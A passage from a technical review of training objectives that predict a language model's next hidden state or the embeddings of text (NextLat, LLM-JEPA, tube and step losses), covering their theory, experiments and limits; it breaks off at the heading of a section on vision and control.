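$$L=L_{\text{next}}+\lambda_h L_h+\lambda_{\text{KL}}L_{\text{KL}}$$

The regression and KL losses use a stop-gradient, which treats the actual next state as a constant, so training has to reduce the error by improving the dynamics model or putting more useful information into $h_t$. Without it, training could instead make the next state easier to predict, for example by dropping details from it. The next-token loss already prevents the extreme case in which all states become identical. On children's stories, the stop-gradient still made later tokens easier to read from the hidden states, and Teoh and colleagues found it essential for high accuracy on puzzles.

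After training, developers can discard the dynamics model, so generation uses the same architecture and amount of computation as before. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, training with a one-step horizon ran as fast as next-token training.

Unlike a multi-token head, the dynamics model receives the tokens in between. In the poker hands example, it has to predict a state that leads to "card" after "high" and one that leads to "house" after "full". The current state therefore has to encode which words go together. The target is also less noisy than a single later token, because the next hidden state represents the model's whole distribution over the token that follows.

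### How information reaches earlier positions

Suppose that a model copying eight random bits has minimised both the next-token loss and the regression loss. After the seventh copied bit, its final state must contain the eighth. After the sixth, its state must be enough to predict the seventh bit and, together with that bit, the next state. Since the next state contains the eighth bit, the state after the sixth must contain both remaining bits. Repeating the argument for earlier positions shows that the filler's state must contain all eight bits. The filler token adds no information, so the separator's state must contain them too. Multi-token prediction would need eight extra heads to enforce this, while next-latent prediction needs only a one-step horizon.

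*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (Kumar and Isola, 2026) shows how training can gradually produce this result. It uses a closely related method in which a transformer computes memory states and a recurrent network learns to predict each memory from the previous one and the next token. In one task, the answer depended on an item much earlier in the sequence, but the loss rewarded each memory for predicting only one output. The transformer still learned to keep the item if errors in predicting the next memory could change the transformer's weights; otherwise, it needed a loss that covered the rest of the sequence. Kumar and Isola infer that each training step can pass the information back by one position, so a dependency across $T$ tokens takes at least $T$ training steps to learn.

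### What the theorem establishes

Teoh and colleagues prove that $h_t$ is a belief state, a summary that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does, if two conditions hold exactly:

$$p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid h_t)=P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})$$

$$p_\psi(h_{t+1}\mid h_t,x_{t+1})=P(h_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t+1})$$

The first condition, next-token consistency, means the output layer computes the correct next-token distribution from $h_t$. The second, transition consistency, means the dynamics model computes the correct next state from $h_t$ and the new token. In an ordinary transformer, the text fully determines the next state, so this condition requires zero regression error.

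The proof works backwards from the end of the text. When only one token remains, the first condition makes the final hidden state a belief state. Suppose that $h_{t+1}$ is a belief state. Starting from $h_t$ alone, the output layer can sample $x_{t+1}$, and the dynamics model can then compute $h_{t+1}$, from which the rest of the text can be sampled with the correct probabilities. So $h_t$ is also a belief state. The proof uses only one-step predictions. It resembles Shalizi and Shalizi's result for recurrent predictors, and it applies here because a recurrent network could also have produced the transformer's final states.

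The theorem does not guarantee compression. A state could contain the entire text so far along with the features needed to predict the next token, and the dynamics model could append each new token to the stored text. This would satisfy both conditions without summarising anything. Any pressure to compress comes from the limited size of the state vector and the dynamics model, which the theorem does not account for.

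It also does not make later tokens easy to decode. It allows the output layer and the dynamics model to be any functions, so a linear probe might fail to find a word that the dynamics model could reach after ten steps. It does not guarantee a finished plan either. A state that stores the lengths of the four roads can be a belief state even if the model hasn't compared the routes.

The theorem's conditions also have to hold exactly, which they never do in a trained model. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026), which adds the same loss to a multimodal model, cites the theorem for the claim that optimising the loss makes hidden states converge to belief states. That claim is stronger than what the theorem proves for a model whose error is small but not zero.

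In practice, a small dynamics model may constrain the transformer more than the theorem does. Suppose a text consists of a hard problem, a filler token and the answer. A next-token model can do the last part of the calculation at the filler's position. Under next-latent prediction, the dynamics model has to predict the filler's state, including the answer, from the state before it. If that three-layer network can't do the remaining calculation, the transformer has to finish it one position earlier to keep the error low. The objective can therefore discourage deferring computation as well as losing information.

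A more powerful dynamics model would put less pressure on $h_t$ to summarise the past. Teoh and colleagues did not study the dynamics model's size systematically, although smaller hidden layers helped on their puzzles. For larger models, they suggest adding attention over a short window of recent states. Attention over all past states would give the dynamics model direct access to the past, so $h_t$ would no longer need to summarise it.

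The transformer can benefit from the summary only indirectly, because later positions cannot attend to the final hidden state that holds it, and the dynamics model is normally absent during generation. Learning to produce the summary helps the transformer only if it improves the lower layers, whose results enter the attention cache.

### Routes through Manhattan

The first experiment used 91 million random drives through Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions between a pickup and a drop-off point. Vafa and colleagues had earlier found that transformers trained on such drives predict legal turns almost perfectly but have internal maps with impossible streets. Teoh and colleagues trained 48-layer models with 88 million parameters on this dataset, using a horizon of eight for both multi-token and next-latent prediction.

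| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes between new pairs of points | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes with random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Sequence compression | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective rank | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |

Sequence compression is the share of cases in which a model continues two different drives identically when both have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states uses. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of states, it equals

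$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

States spread equally over 50 directions, for instance, have an effective rank of 50.

Multi-token prediction achieved all of next-latent prediction's gain in robustness to detours and about 95% of its reduction in effective rank. Next-latent prediction had a clear advantage only in sequence compression. Teoh and colleagues give no error ranges for these figures. Predicting further ahead does not always produce compact states. The joint multi-token method from *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* had an effective rank of 215.8 and a sequence compression of only 0.32.

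The multi-token result also shows that effective rank and sequence compression measure different things, because the rank fell by almost two thirds while compression did not improve. Hong proves that any invertible linear change to the hidden states leaves all next-token predictions the same once the output layer compensates for it. Such a change can stretch one direction until it dominates the others, which brings the effective rank close to one without removing any information. A lower rank may therefore reflect how the model scales its states rather than what it stores. The multi-token states were also measured at a slightly different place, after an extra layer belonging to the next-token head.

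A different weakness of sequence compression is that a model that continued every drive in the same way would score a perfect 1.00. The measure should therefore be paired with a test of whether the model distinguishes between different intersections. Multi-token training did worse on such a test in experiments by Zhong and colleagues. Teoh and colleagues do not report one, but the high share of valid routes makes it unlikely that their model merged many intersections with different exits.

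### Countdown and path-star

The largest differences appeared on Countdown. For example, given the numbers 14, 83, 88 and 91 and the target 23, a model can write 83 − 14 = 69, 91 − 88 = 3 and 69 ÷ 3 = 23. Teoh and colleagues trained the models on 500,000 problems and tested them on targets they had not seen. Every model had eight blank tokens before the solution to allow extra computation. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

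| Objective | Horizon 1 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| Next-latent | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

Next-token training reached 33.1%, and the Belief State Transformer reached 42.3%. Next-latent prediction led multi-token prediction by more than 15 points at a horizon of one but by only 1.4 points at a horizon of eight. Its main advantage here is working with a short horizon. This fits the argument that information can travel back through a chain of one-step predictions.

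An ablation supports this explanation. With a horizon of one, the regression loss alone gave 50.7%, while the KL loss alone gave 38.2%, about the same as multi-token prediction. The hidden-state target therefore accounts for most of the gain. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that predicting states can teach a model something that predicting one extra token does not.

Teoh and colleagues also report that models make most of their arithmetic errors in the last equation, where a model that has made a wrong step earlier writes a false equation to reach the target. At a horizon of one, the next-latent model got 54.8% of its last equations right, compared with 42.3% for the next best model. These figures are identical to the two models' overall accuracies, so they are not separate evidence of planning. They presumably match because the models almost always write the target as the final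 result.

Czinczoll and colleagues ran a more informative test by checking after each equation whether the remaining numbers could still produce the target. Models trained to predict several tokens or later hidden states left the target reachable more often than next-token models did, starting with the first equation. They had evidently learned to choose better first steps, at least on Countdown.

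Their own method, LightMTP, does not see the tokens in between. With a horizon of one, it solved about 50% of the problems, and with a horizon of eight, 56% to 57%. Linear multi-token heads reached 58.9% at the longer horizon, so here too predicting hidden states had no advantage over predicting tokens. Next-token training did much better in these experiments and in those of Huang and colleagues than the 33.1% that Teoh and colleagues report. The setups differ, but the variation suggests that the large gain over next-token training depends heavily on the baseline.

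On the path-star task, Teoh and colleagues used 200,000 fixed training graphs and three graph shapes: two arms with ten-node paths, five arms with five-node paths, and seven arms with seven-node paths. Next-latent prediction solved almost every new graph of each shape. The Belief State Transformer solved the first two shapes but began to fail on the third, and multi-token prediction did not solve all three. The prediction horizon was long enough to reach the goal from the centre, so these results do not show that one-step predictions would have been enough. Multi-token prediction's failures depend on the setup, since Huang and colleagues got perfect accuracy with it on five-arm graphs.

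Adding the next-latent loss to Mamba also raised its accuracy on graphs with five arms. Mamba already compresses the past into a memory of fixed size, yet with ordinary training it did no better than guessing in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. Compressing the past therefore isn't enough to teach a model to search. On this task, the benefit probably comes largely from the extra training signal, which can reward the intermediate steps of the search.

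### Probing stories 20 tokens ahead

To test the method on language, Teoh and colleagues trained eight-layer models on TinyStories, a set of 2.7 million short synthetic stories. They froze the models and trained 20 linear probes on each, one for every distance from one to 20 tokens ahead. Next-latent training, with a horizon of either one or eight, produced the best probe results at long distances. It also matched next-token training at predicting the next token, where the Belief State Transformer and both multi-token methods did worse.

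The result confirms that the objective puts more information about later text into the final hidden state, in a form that a linear probe can read. But it does not show that the next-token model lacked this information. Each probe read only one vector, while a transformer can also use lower layers and every earlier position through its attention cache. The final hidden state is the least likely place for a next-token model to store information for later use. A fairer comparison would give the probe access to the cache, or test whether the models differ in how well they predict the later tokens when they reach them.

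Information about the topic or the main character can also improve a probe's predictions 20 tokens ahead, even if the model has not chosen a particular word. Teoh and colleagues argue that this information is essential for coherent stories, but they did not compare the coherence of the stories the models wrote.

### Small effects on ordinary text

The largest experiment trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests.

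| Objective | Horizon | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | – | 10.52 | 58.82% |
| Multi-token | 1 | 10.90 | 58.73% |
| Multi-token | 2 | 11.00 | 58.69% |
| Next-latent | 1 | 10.83 | 58.79% |
| Next-latent | 2 | 10.88 | 59.21% |

With a horizon of two, next-latent prediction raised average accuracy by 0.39 points. It was better than next-token training on five of the eight benchmarks and worse on three. With a horizon of one, which is all the theorem requires, accuracy did not improve. Teoh and colleagues call the gains modest and inconsistent. The gains may be no larger than the variation between training runs, which the paper does not estimate at this scale.

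The increase in perplexity from 10.52 to 10.88 corresponds to about 0.034 nats per token. One likely reason for it is that the final hidden state now has to support later predictions as well as the next one. The increase is smaller than with multi-token prediction. But even though the objective still includes the next-token loss, the model becomes somewhat less accurate at predicting the next token, which is the task it performs during generation.

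The multi-token baseline may also be weaker than necessary, since Teoh improved it by removing noise from its training signal. NextLat's KL loss avoids the same noise, so part of its advantage over standard multi-token prediction on text may come from less noise rather than from predicting hidden states. Comparing NextLat with the improved multi-token method would help separate the two effects.

An independent test also found a small benefit. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) used one-step next-latent prediction in the BabyLM challenge, which limits the amount of training text. With 10 million words, it raised accuracy at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by 0.83 percentage points in a matched comparison. The models' word probabilities also explained more of the variation in human reading measures. A change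 to the attention mechanism had a larger effect on grammar accuracy, about 2.5 points. With 100 million words, the next-latent loss changed accuracy by only 0.06 points in the one comparison that used the same random seed, while repeated runs of the next-token model varied by about one point.

### When a small latent error misleads

A low regression error seems to suggest that a model has good summaries of the past and that the dynamics model can run far ahead. Hong examines when these inferences hold by distinguishing three kinds of error. The first, $R_{\text{tok}}$, is the ordinary next-token loss. The other two concern a map $f$ that predicts the next hidden state $z_{t+1}$:

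$$R_1=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(z_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2,\qquad R_H=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat z_{t+H}-z_{t+H}\rVert^2$$

$R_1$ measures the error of a single step from a true state. $R_H$ measures the error after $H$ steps of a free rollout, in which the map continues from its own outputs. Hong shows that a small value of one implies a small value of the other only under further conditions.

| Small error | Tempting conclusion | Condition |
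|---|---|---|
| One-step latent error | Good token predictions | The state determines the next-token distribution, and an output layer can read it |
| One-step latent error | Accurate rollouts of any length | The map shrinks differences between states |
| Next-token loss | Accurate rollouts | A low token loss alone is not enough |

The simplest failure is collapse, where every hidden state is the same vector. A constant map then predicts every state without error, any number of steps ahead. But the output layer has no information about the text, so it can do no better than assign each token its overall frequency. NextLat avoids total collapse because it keeps the next-token loss.

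Training can still partly fail in the copying task, because a very small error does not force the separator's state to contain all eight bits, though zero error would. At the filler, the next token depends only on the first bit, so the filler's state can store the other seven at any scale without changing the next-token prediction. If the model scales those seven down by a factor of 1,000, leaving them out of the separator's state adds only a millionth as much squared error at the filler as it would at full scale. A one-step KL loss would not penalize the omission, because it compares only predictions of the first bit.

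Hong's second example has perfect token predictions but poor rollouts. The part of the hidden state that the output layer ignores changes at random, so the rollout error grows in proportion to the number of steps. The example does not apply directly to NextLat because NextLat's dynamics model, unlike Hong's map, receives the new tokens. It can therefore follow any change that the new token and the current state determine. Its rollouts would still drift if the current state lacked information that the next state contains.

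Even small errors can grow when a map works from its own outputs. Suppose each step has a root-mean-square error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the map multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$. Hong shows that

$$\sqrt{R_H}\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1})$$

For the same one-step error, the bound after ten steps is about $6.5\varepsilon$ for $L=0.9$, $10\varepsilon$ for $L=1$ and $16\varepsilon$ for $L=1.1$.

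Experiments confirm that one-step error is an imperfect guide. Kumar and Isola found that it only partly predicted how far their recurrent networks drifted in free rollouts. After further training on their own memories, the networks drifted more at first, but the drift levelled off much lower. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, NextLat's regression error rose near the end of training, while the dynamics model kept getting better at drafting tokens. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the scale or geometry of the hidden states had changed. Hong's result on invertible changes makes this plausible, since doubling all the states would quadruple the squared error without affecting any token prediction.

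Drafting tests rollouts more directly. The output layer writes each token, the dynamics model updates the state between tokens, and the full transformer then checks the draft. With a training horizon of two, the transformer accepted an average of 4.6 drafted tokens on Wikipedia and 2.8 on code, not counting the first token, which is correct by construction. This made generation up to 3.3 times faster. The accepted drafts also show that one final hidden state contained enough information for a small network without attention to continue the text for several tokens. This is stronger evidence than a linear probe gives, although it covers only a few words.

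Much longer rollouts worked in a task with simple states. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track the order of five objects through 12 rearrangements, using the regression loss and one-step predictions only. When they ran the dynamics model alone on sequences of 36 rearrangements, it was more than 95% accurate, while the transformer failed beyond its training length. Unlike ordinary text, this task has a short list of possible states (60 orders), so the dynamics model may be able to correct small errors by returning to the nearest valid one.

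## Predicting embeddings of text: paired views, reasoning steps and masked spans

In next-latent prediction, the target is the model's own next hidden state. Embedding prediction also covers targets that an encoder computes from other content, such as a missing phrase or the program that matches a description. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the encoder turns two pieces of content, $x$ and $y$, into vectors, and a predictor tries to get from the first vector to the second:

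$$L=d\big(\text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(x)),\ \text{Enc}(y)\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two vectors. If $x$ is a question and $y$ is its answer, training could make the state at the end of the question summarize the whole answer. Next-token training does not require any single state to do this.

This loss alone permits collapse, in which the encoder gives every text the same vector and every prediction is perfect. Researchers try to prevent this by adding a term that keeps the vectors spread out, by taking the targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that receives no gradient, or by keeping a loss on tokens.

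### A description and its code

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, kept the next-token loss and added an embedding loss to it. Their main data are pairs that express the same thing in English and in code. One description reads "lines with a number or a character before a vowel", and its partner is a regular expression, a pattern that programs use to search text. The combined loss is

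$$L=L_{\text{next}}+\lambda\, d\big(\text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(\text{Text})),\ \text{Enc}(\text{Code})\big)$$

The embedding part works as follows:

1. The model processes the description and the code together, but a mask stops each from attending to the other.
2. The final hidden state at the last token of each part serves as its embedding.
3. Up to four special tokens after the description give the model extra computation for its prediction. With none, the description's embedding is itself the prediction.
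4. The loss is smallest when the predicted vector and the code's embedding point in the same direction.

The extra pass roughly doubles the compute needed for training, although applying the embedding loss to only a quarter of the batches worked about as well. Generation does not change. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Task | Next-token loss | Combined loss |
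|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Regular expressions | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Regular expressions | 33.7% | 43.1% |
| OpenELM-1.1B | Regular expressions | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Regular expressions | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Database queries | 47.5% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | School maths | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Choosing a continuation | 69.4% | 70.5% |

The gains are large where ordinary fine-tuning did poorly and small where it did well. After choosing the learning rate that worked best for ordinary training, Huang and colleagues searched a grid of 20 settings for the combined loss, which gave it more chances to do well. This extra search could explain a gain of 0.4 points, but not one of 14.

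Next-token training alone did not reduce the embedding loss, so adding that loss teaches the model something different. But the embedding loss can't replace the next-token loss, because a model trained only on the embedding loss produced nothing but empty outputs and scored 0%.

An ablation makes it less likely that the gains arise because the state at the end of the description now holds a plan for the code. When Huang and colleagues reversed the direction and trained the model to predict the description's embedding from the code, accuracy was still 65.7%, well above the 57.3% of ordinary training. The model only writes code from descriptions, so a plan for the output can hardly account for that part of the gain. Huang and colleagues describe the embedding loss as mainly a regulariser, a term that constrains what the model learns.

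They also found that after the combined training, a linear map could turn description embeddings into code embeddings with an error of about 4, compared with 3,035 after ordinary fine-tuning. They see this as a sign of useful structure. But they did not adjust the error for the length or spread of the vectors, so it would also fall if the embeddings had shrunk or become much more alike.

Wyatt and colleagues see the method's need for naturally paired data as its main limitation. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, add that close agreement between paired embeddings does not guarantee accurate predictions. Their version stores training pairs in a memory and retrieves relevant ones for additional training. It outperformed LLM-JEPA across four datasets.

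### Straightening the path of hidden states

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, removed the need for pairs. They suppose that the hidden states of an error-free text move along a nearly straight path, at least over short stretches, and that sideways deviations are noise. Training picks three random positions $s<r<t$ in a text and compares the directions of the two moves between their final hidden states:

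$$L_{\text{tube}}=1-\cos(h_t-h_r,\ h_r-h_s)$$

The loss is 0 if both moves point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if the second move reverses the first. It needs no second pass or predictor network, and adding a learned linear predictor made the results worse.

After ordinary fine-tuning, this loss was about 1.4, close to the 1.5 expected for independent states. A random walk in many dimensions would score about 1.0, because its successive moves are unrelated, so the path seems more erratic than the Brownian motion to which Huang and colleagues compare it. The final hidden states of an ordinary model therefore seem to have little continuity from one position to the next, as one would expect if each mainly serves to predict its own next token.

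The best weight for the new loss was usually between 0.01 and 0.08. A small weight makes sense because zero loss would require a perfectly straight path. Once the states at $s$ and $r$ were fixed, every possible later state would have to lie on the same ray, so two different continuations could differ only in their distance along it.

With this loss, Llama-3.2-1B learned regular expressions as well from one sixteenth of the data as it did with ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. Huang and colleagues go too far when they say that this violates the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its training data. Those laws describe typical pretraining on large text collections, and this was fine-tuning on one narrow dataset. The method needed less data here but not less compute, because they repeated the smaller dataset 16 times as often.

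Their results also affect how to interpret LLM-JEPA's accuracy figures. Some correct expressions in the dataset end in `.*` and others in the equivalent `.*.*`, but the scoring requires an exact match. On expressions ending in `.*`, ordinary fine-tuning scored 29.9%, LLM-JEPA 68.9% and the tube loss 88.5%. Some of the improvement on this dataset may therefore come from reproducing its notation rather than from understanding the descriptions better.

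### Straightening at the ends of reasoning steps

*Semantic Step Prediction* (Yuan, 2026) asked whether it matters where training straightens the path. In solutions to 6,132 competition maths problems, Yuan inserted a marker after the question and after each reasoning step. Let $z_k$ be the hidden state at marker $k$. The step loss applies the same cosine formula to $z_k$ at three consecutive markers, which encourages the move across one step to point in the same direction as the move across the next.

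To measure how predictable the states are, Yuan extended the latest move in a straight line and compared the result with the state that the model actually reached $m$ steps later:

$$\hat z_{k+m}=z_k+m\,(z_k-z_{k-1}),\qquad \text{error}_m=\text{average of }\frac{\lVert\hat z_{k+m}-z_{k+m}\rVert^2}{\lVert z_{k+m}\rVert^2}$$

The experiment compared six variants of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yuan measured the errors on 3,400 worked solutions from another dataset and accuracy on 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K.

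| Variant | Error, 1 step ahead | Error, 3 steps ahead | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen pretrained model | 0.955 | 5.688 | 68.8% |
| Next-token loss only | 0.600 | 2.797 | 73.0% |
| Next-token loss, straightened at random tokens | 0.226 | 0.836 | 66.9% |
| Next-token loss, straightened at random markers | 0.010 | 0.155 | not reported |
| Next-token loss, straightened at consecutive markers | 0.006 | 0.093 | 73.0% |
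| Step loss only | 0.006 | 0.116 | 69.3% |

Straightening at consecutive markers made the next step's state about 168 times more predictable than in the frozen model. The factor was 335 in Llama-3.2-1B and 39 in a general-purpose Qwen model. But the model solved 963 problems both with and without the step loss.

The fall in the error is not surprising, because the loss optimizes almost the same quantity that the error measures. If successive moves are parallel and equally long, repeating the last one gives the next state exactly. Yuan acknowledges this for predictions one step ahead but treats the longer predictions as independent support. They are only partly independent, because a path that is straight over one step will often be nearly straight over three.

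A small error could also mean that the states hardly change between markers, because the formula divides by the length of the whole state rather than the length of the change. In another test, the vector closest to the extrapolated one was the state at the correct step in 92.2% of cases. The states at different steps therefore remained distinguishable, which counts against complete collapse.

Even so, a model whose states are easy to forecast may have recorded less of what it has just worked out. The extrapolation uses only states from before the next step is written, so if it is almost exactly right, anything surprising in that step can have changed the new state only slightly.

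This need not harm the answer, because Yuan's test covers only final hidden states, and the details of each step remain in the attention cache. This may explain why a 100-fold drop in error compared with ordinary fine-tuning had no effect on accuracy.

Variants with more predictable states were not consistently more accurate. The variant trained on the step loss alone had the smallest prediction errors when Yuan replaced the straight line with a small trained network, yet it solved 3.7 percentage points fewer problems than the variant that also had the next-token loss. The random-token variant's states were more predictable than those of the ordinary fine-tuned model, but its answers were less accurate. Its loss may have been weighted too heavily. Yuan gives the step loss a weight of 1, and if the random-token loss had the same weight, it would be far above the range that worked best for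 Huang and colleagues.

Yuan also tested whether a smooth path indicates correct reasoning and found little evidence that it does. Using smoothness to detect solutions that contain a mistake gave an AUC of 0.509 in the frozen model and 0.564 after step training, where 0.5 is chance. Smoothness located the mistaken step less often than random guessing would.

### When one vector has to stand for many continuations

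Dinh and Vo (2026) make a more basic objection in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*. Most gaps in a text have several valid fillings, so a predictor trained with squared error does best by predicting the average of their embeddings.

Suppose that the last word of the carrot couplet is equally likely to be "rabbit" or "habit", and that the encoder gives them the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The first number represents the rhyme sound, which they share, and the second distinguishes the words. The best single prediction is

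$$\tfrac12(1,1)+\tfrac12(1,-1)=(1,0)$$

This vector has the right sound but matches neither word, and its squared error is 1 whichever word comes. No predictor can lower that error. More generally, if $m$ continuations each have probability at least $\alpha$ and their vectors are at least $\Delta$ apart, Dinh and Vo prove that the error of even the best predictor is at least $\alpha^2m(m-1)\Delta^2/2$. In the example, $m=2$, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $\Delta=2$, so the bound equals the error of 1.

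The encoder can lower the error by changing the targets. If it halves the second number, the error falls to $\tfrac14$. If it sets the number to zero, both the error and the difference between the words disappear. Ambiguous text therefore creates an incentive for partial collapse.

Averaging does not always lose information. If "rabbit" had a probability of 90%, the best prediction would be $(1,\,0.8)$, and one could recover the probability from it. With more words, the average still determines all the probabilities as long as the words' vectors are affinely independent, meaning that no vector is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add to 1. This cannot hold for the whole vocabulary at once, because a vocabulary has far more words than a hidden state has dimensions. But the incentive to merge the targets seems a more serious problem than the averaging.

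To test their argument, Dinh and Vo trained a text encoder only to predict the embeddings of masked spans, with targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. Training became unstable, and the states for different sentences pointed in almost the same direction. In a separate comparison on three million sentences, the encoder classified film reviews with 50.0% accuracy, which is chance, while BERT, an encoder trained to predict masked words, reached 81.9%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder scored 33.3%, also chance, and BERT scored 59.7%.

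The collapse is clear, but the evidence that ambiguity caused it is weaker. Dinh and Vo report that poor predictability came before collapse in their main run. But in five repeats, the states already pointed in nearly the same direction early in training, so it is hard to tell which came first. Dinh and Vo also found that targets varied about twice as much for text as for images midway through training. However, they sampled different words to fill the gap in text, but only added noise to the same picture for images. Adding noise understates how many different things a hidden region could contain.

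Wyatt and colleagues describe data2vec, an earlier method that predicts embeddings without predicting tokens and achieved competitive results on language as well as on images and speech. Predicting embeddings of masked text can therefore work under some conditions, even if Dinh and Vo's recipe fails. They cite data2vec as a precursor but did not include it in their comparison.

One explanation for LLM-JEPA's success is that its next-token loss preserves alternatives that an average would blur together. Its paired views also help, because a description of a regular expression leaves few possible answers. Next-latent prediction avoids most of this averaging problem by giving its predictor the next token.

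A term that keeps the embeddings spread out would solve only part of the problem. Dinh and Vo point out that such a term controls how the vectors are distributed over all texts, not how they vary for one context. An encoder could satisfy it by filling its vectors with variation that no context can predict.

### Two comparisons with matched baselines

*Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) examines whether an embedding loss adds anything useful if a token loss already prevents collapse. Boukhari trained one encoder to predict masked words and another to predict both masked words and the embeddings of masked spans. Both encoders had the same architecture and trained on the same Wikipedia text.

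| Test on frozen embeddings | Both losses | Masked words only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | 67.6% | 68.7% |
| Paraphrase (F1) | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| Inference between sentences (accuracy) | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| Sentence similarity (rank correlation) | 0.281 | 0.283 |

The combined objective spread the embeddings more evenly and made individual words harder to read from them, by about five to nine percentage points with one way of pooling the states. But probes for meaning did about equally well on both encoders, so the model did not clearly use the freed capacity for meaning. Boukhari expects an advantage to appear with longer training, which the experiment can't rule out because both encoders were still weak after only three passes over the data.

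The embedding loss in that experiment affects only training. *LS-AR* (Gupta and Pignatelli, 2026) instead gives the decoder a predicted embedding to use while it generates its output. A small network first learns to take a stated goal and predict the average embedding of the correct sequence of actions. The decoder then trains on next-token prediction, with the predicted embedding adjusting the activations in each of its layers.

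In one task, the model had to recall an item named in the goal after 1,024 tokens of irrelevant text, although it could attend to only the last 500 tokens. It succeeded every time, while an ordinary decoder with about as many parameters scored 0%. The ordinary decoder had no access to the goal by then, so any method of carrying the goal forward would have beaten it. The result shows that one vector can preserve a simple goal, but it doesn't show that predicting the future made the vector better at this than encoding the goal alone would have.

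The second task was to rearrange five blocks into a target configuration, sometimes after a forced mistake.

| Model | No mistake | One mistake | Two mistakes | Six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | 96% | 71% | 6% | 0% |
| Fixed predicted vector | 95% | 66% | 5% | 0% |
| Vector updated after each action | 98% | 89% | 7% | 0% |

The predicted embedding alone gave no advantage. The improvement after one mistake came from updating the vector as the actions proceeded, and Gupta and Pignatelli trained the updating network with the next-token loss. So this experiment is stronger evidence for keeping a separate, revisable record of the goal than for predicting embeddings.

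Gupta and Pignatelli showed that a vector can control a whole plan. They hid the written goal in 30% of training steps, then tested the model with a vector for a different goal. It achieved the vector's goal in 67.2% of cases and the written goal in 1.4%. When the written goal was never hidden during training, the model achieved the vector's goal in 0.4% of cases and the written goal in 56.2%. Whether the decoder relied on the vector or the text thus depended on which it had needed during training.

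### Next-token prediction as a form of embedding prediction

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, question whether the two kinds of training are as different as they look. Let $h(c)$ be the final hidden state after the context $c$, and let $w_v$ be the output vector for token $v$. The usual loss for the correct token $y$ splits into two parts:

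$$-\log P(y\mid c)=\underbrace{-\,h(c)\cdot w_y}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\log\sum_v e^{\,h(c)\cdot w_v}}_{\text{prevents collapse}}$$

The first part of the next-token loss rewards a hidden state for matching the vector of the next token, as in a JEPA. The second part penalises a state that matches every token. If all tokens collapsed to the same vector, the loss would be high, because the two parts would add up to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, the same loss as guessing uniformly.

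The formula also shows how next-token prediction avoids the averaging problem. At the optimum, the score $h(c)\cdot w_v$ equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so the state $h(c)$ represents the entire distribution even though it is a single vector. Dinh and Vo's masked-span model also predicts a vector, but it measures only the distance to one target, while the next-token model compares its prediction with every alternative.

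Balestriero and LeCun emphasise another difference, the choice of views, which are the two pieces of content that training treats as related. In next-token prediction, the views are the beginning of a text and its next token, which share an author's wording and style. Two captions that different people wrote for the same photograph mostly share what the photograph shows. Training on such pairs should lead the model to represent the scene and ignore the wording.

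They tested this by training small text encoders on photo captions and measuring the overlap between each caption's ten nearest neighbours and those of its photograph in a separately trained image model. Training to predict embeddings gave an overlap of 6.2% when it paired different captions of one photograph and 4.7% when it paired two masked versions of one caption. Next-token prediction gave 4.2%, and chance was 1%. Giving the next-token model both captions of a photograph in one text raised its score only to 4.3%. The larger gain therefore came only from combining embedding prediction with different captions of the same photograph.

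Unlike Dinh and Vo's encoder, the masked version also did not collapse. It matched the embeddings of partly masked excerpts from one caption, without predicting embeddings for the missing words, and included a term that kept the embeddings spread out. With larger collections of captions, training on different descriptions of the same image needed about 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same agreement with an image model.

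The mathematical link is exact, but Balestriero and LeCun call its use to explain language models heuristic, because their theorems about views do not cover next-token training. Their measure also captures agreement with images rather than the information a model holds about its own later text. Discarding the wording can make that information harder to recover. Two poets describing the same man and carrot would probably choose different rhymes, so an encoder trained to keep only what their couplets share would keep the carrot but lose the rhyme word "rabbit".

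## Embedding prediction in vision and control: what is kept and what a planner can use

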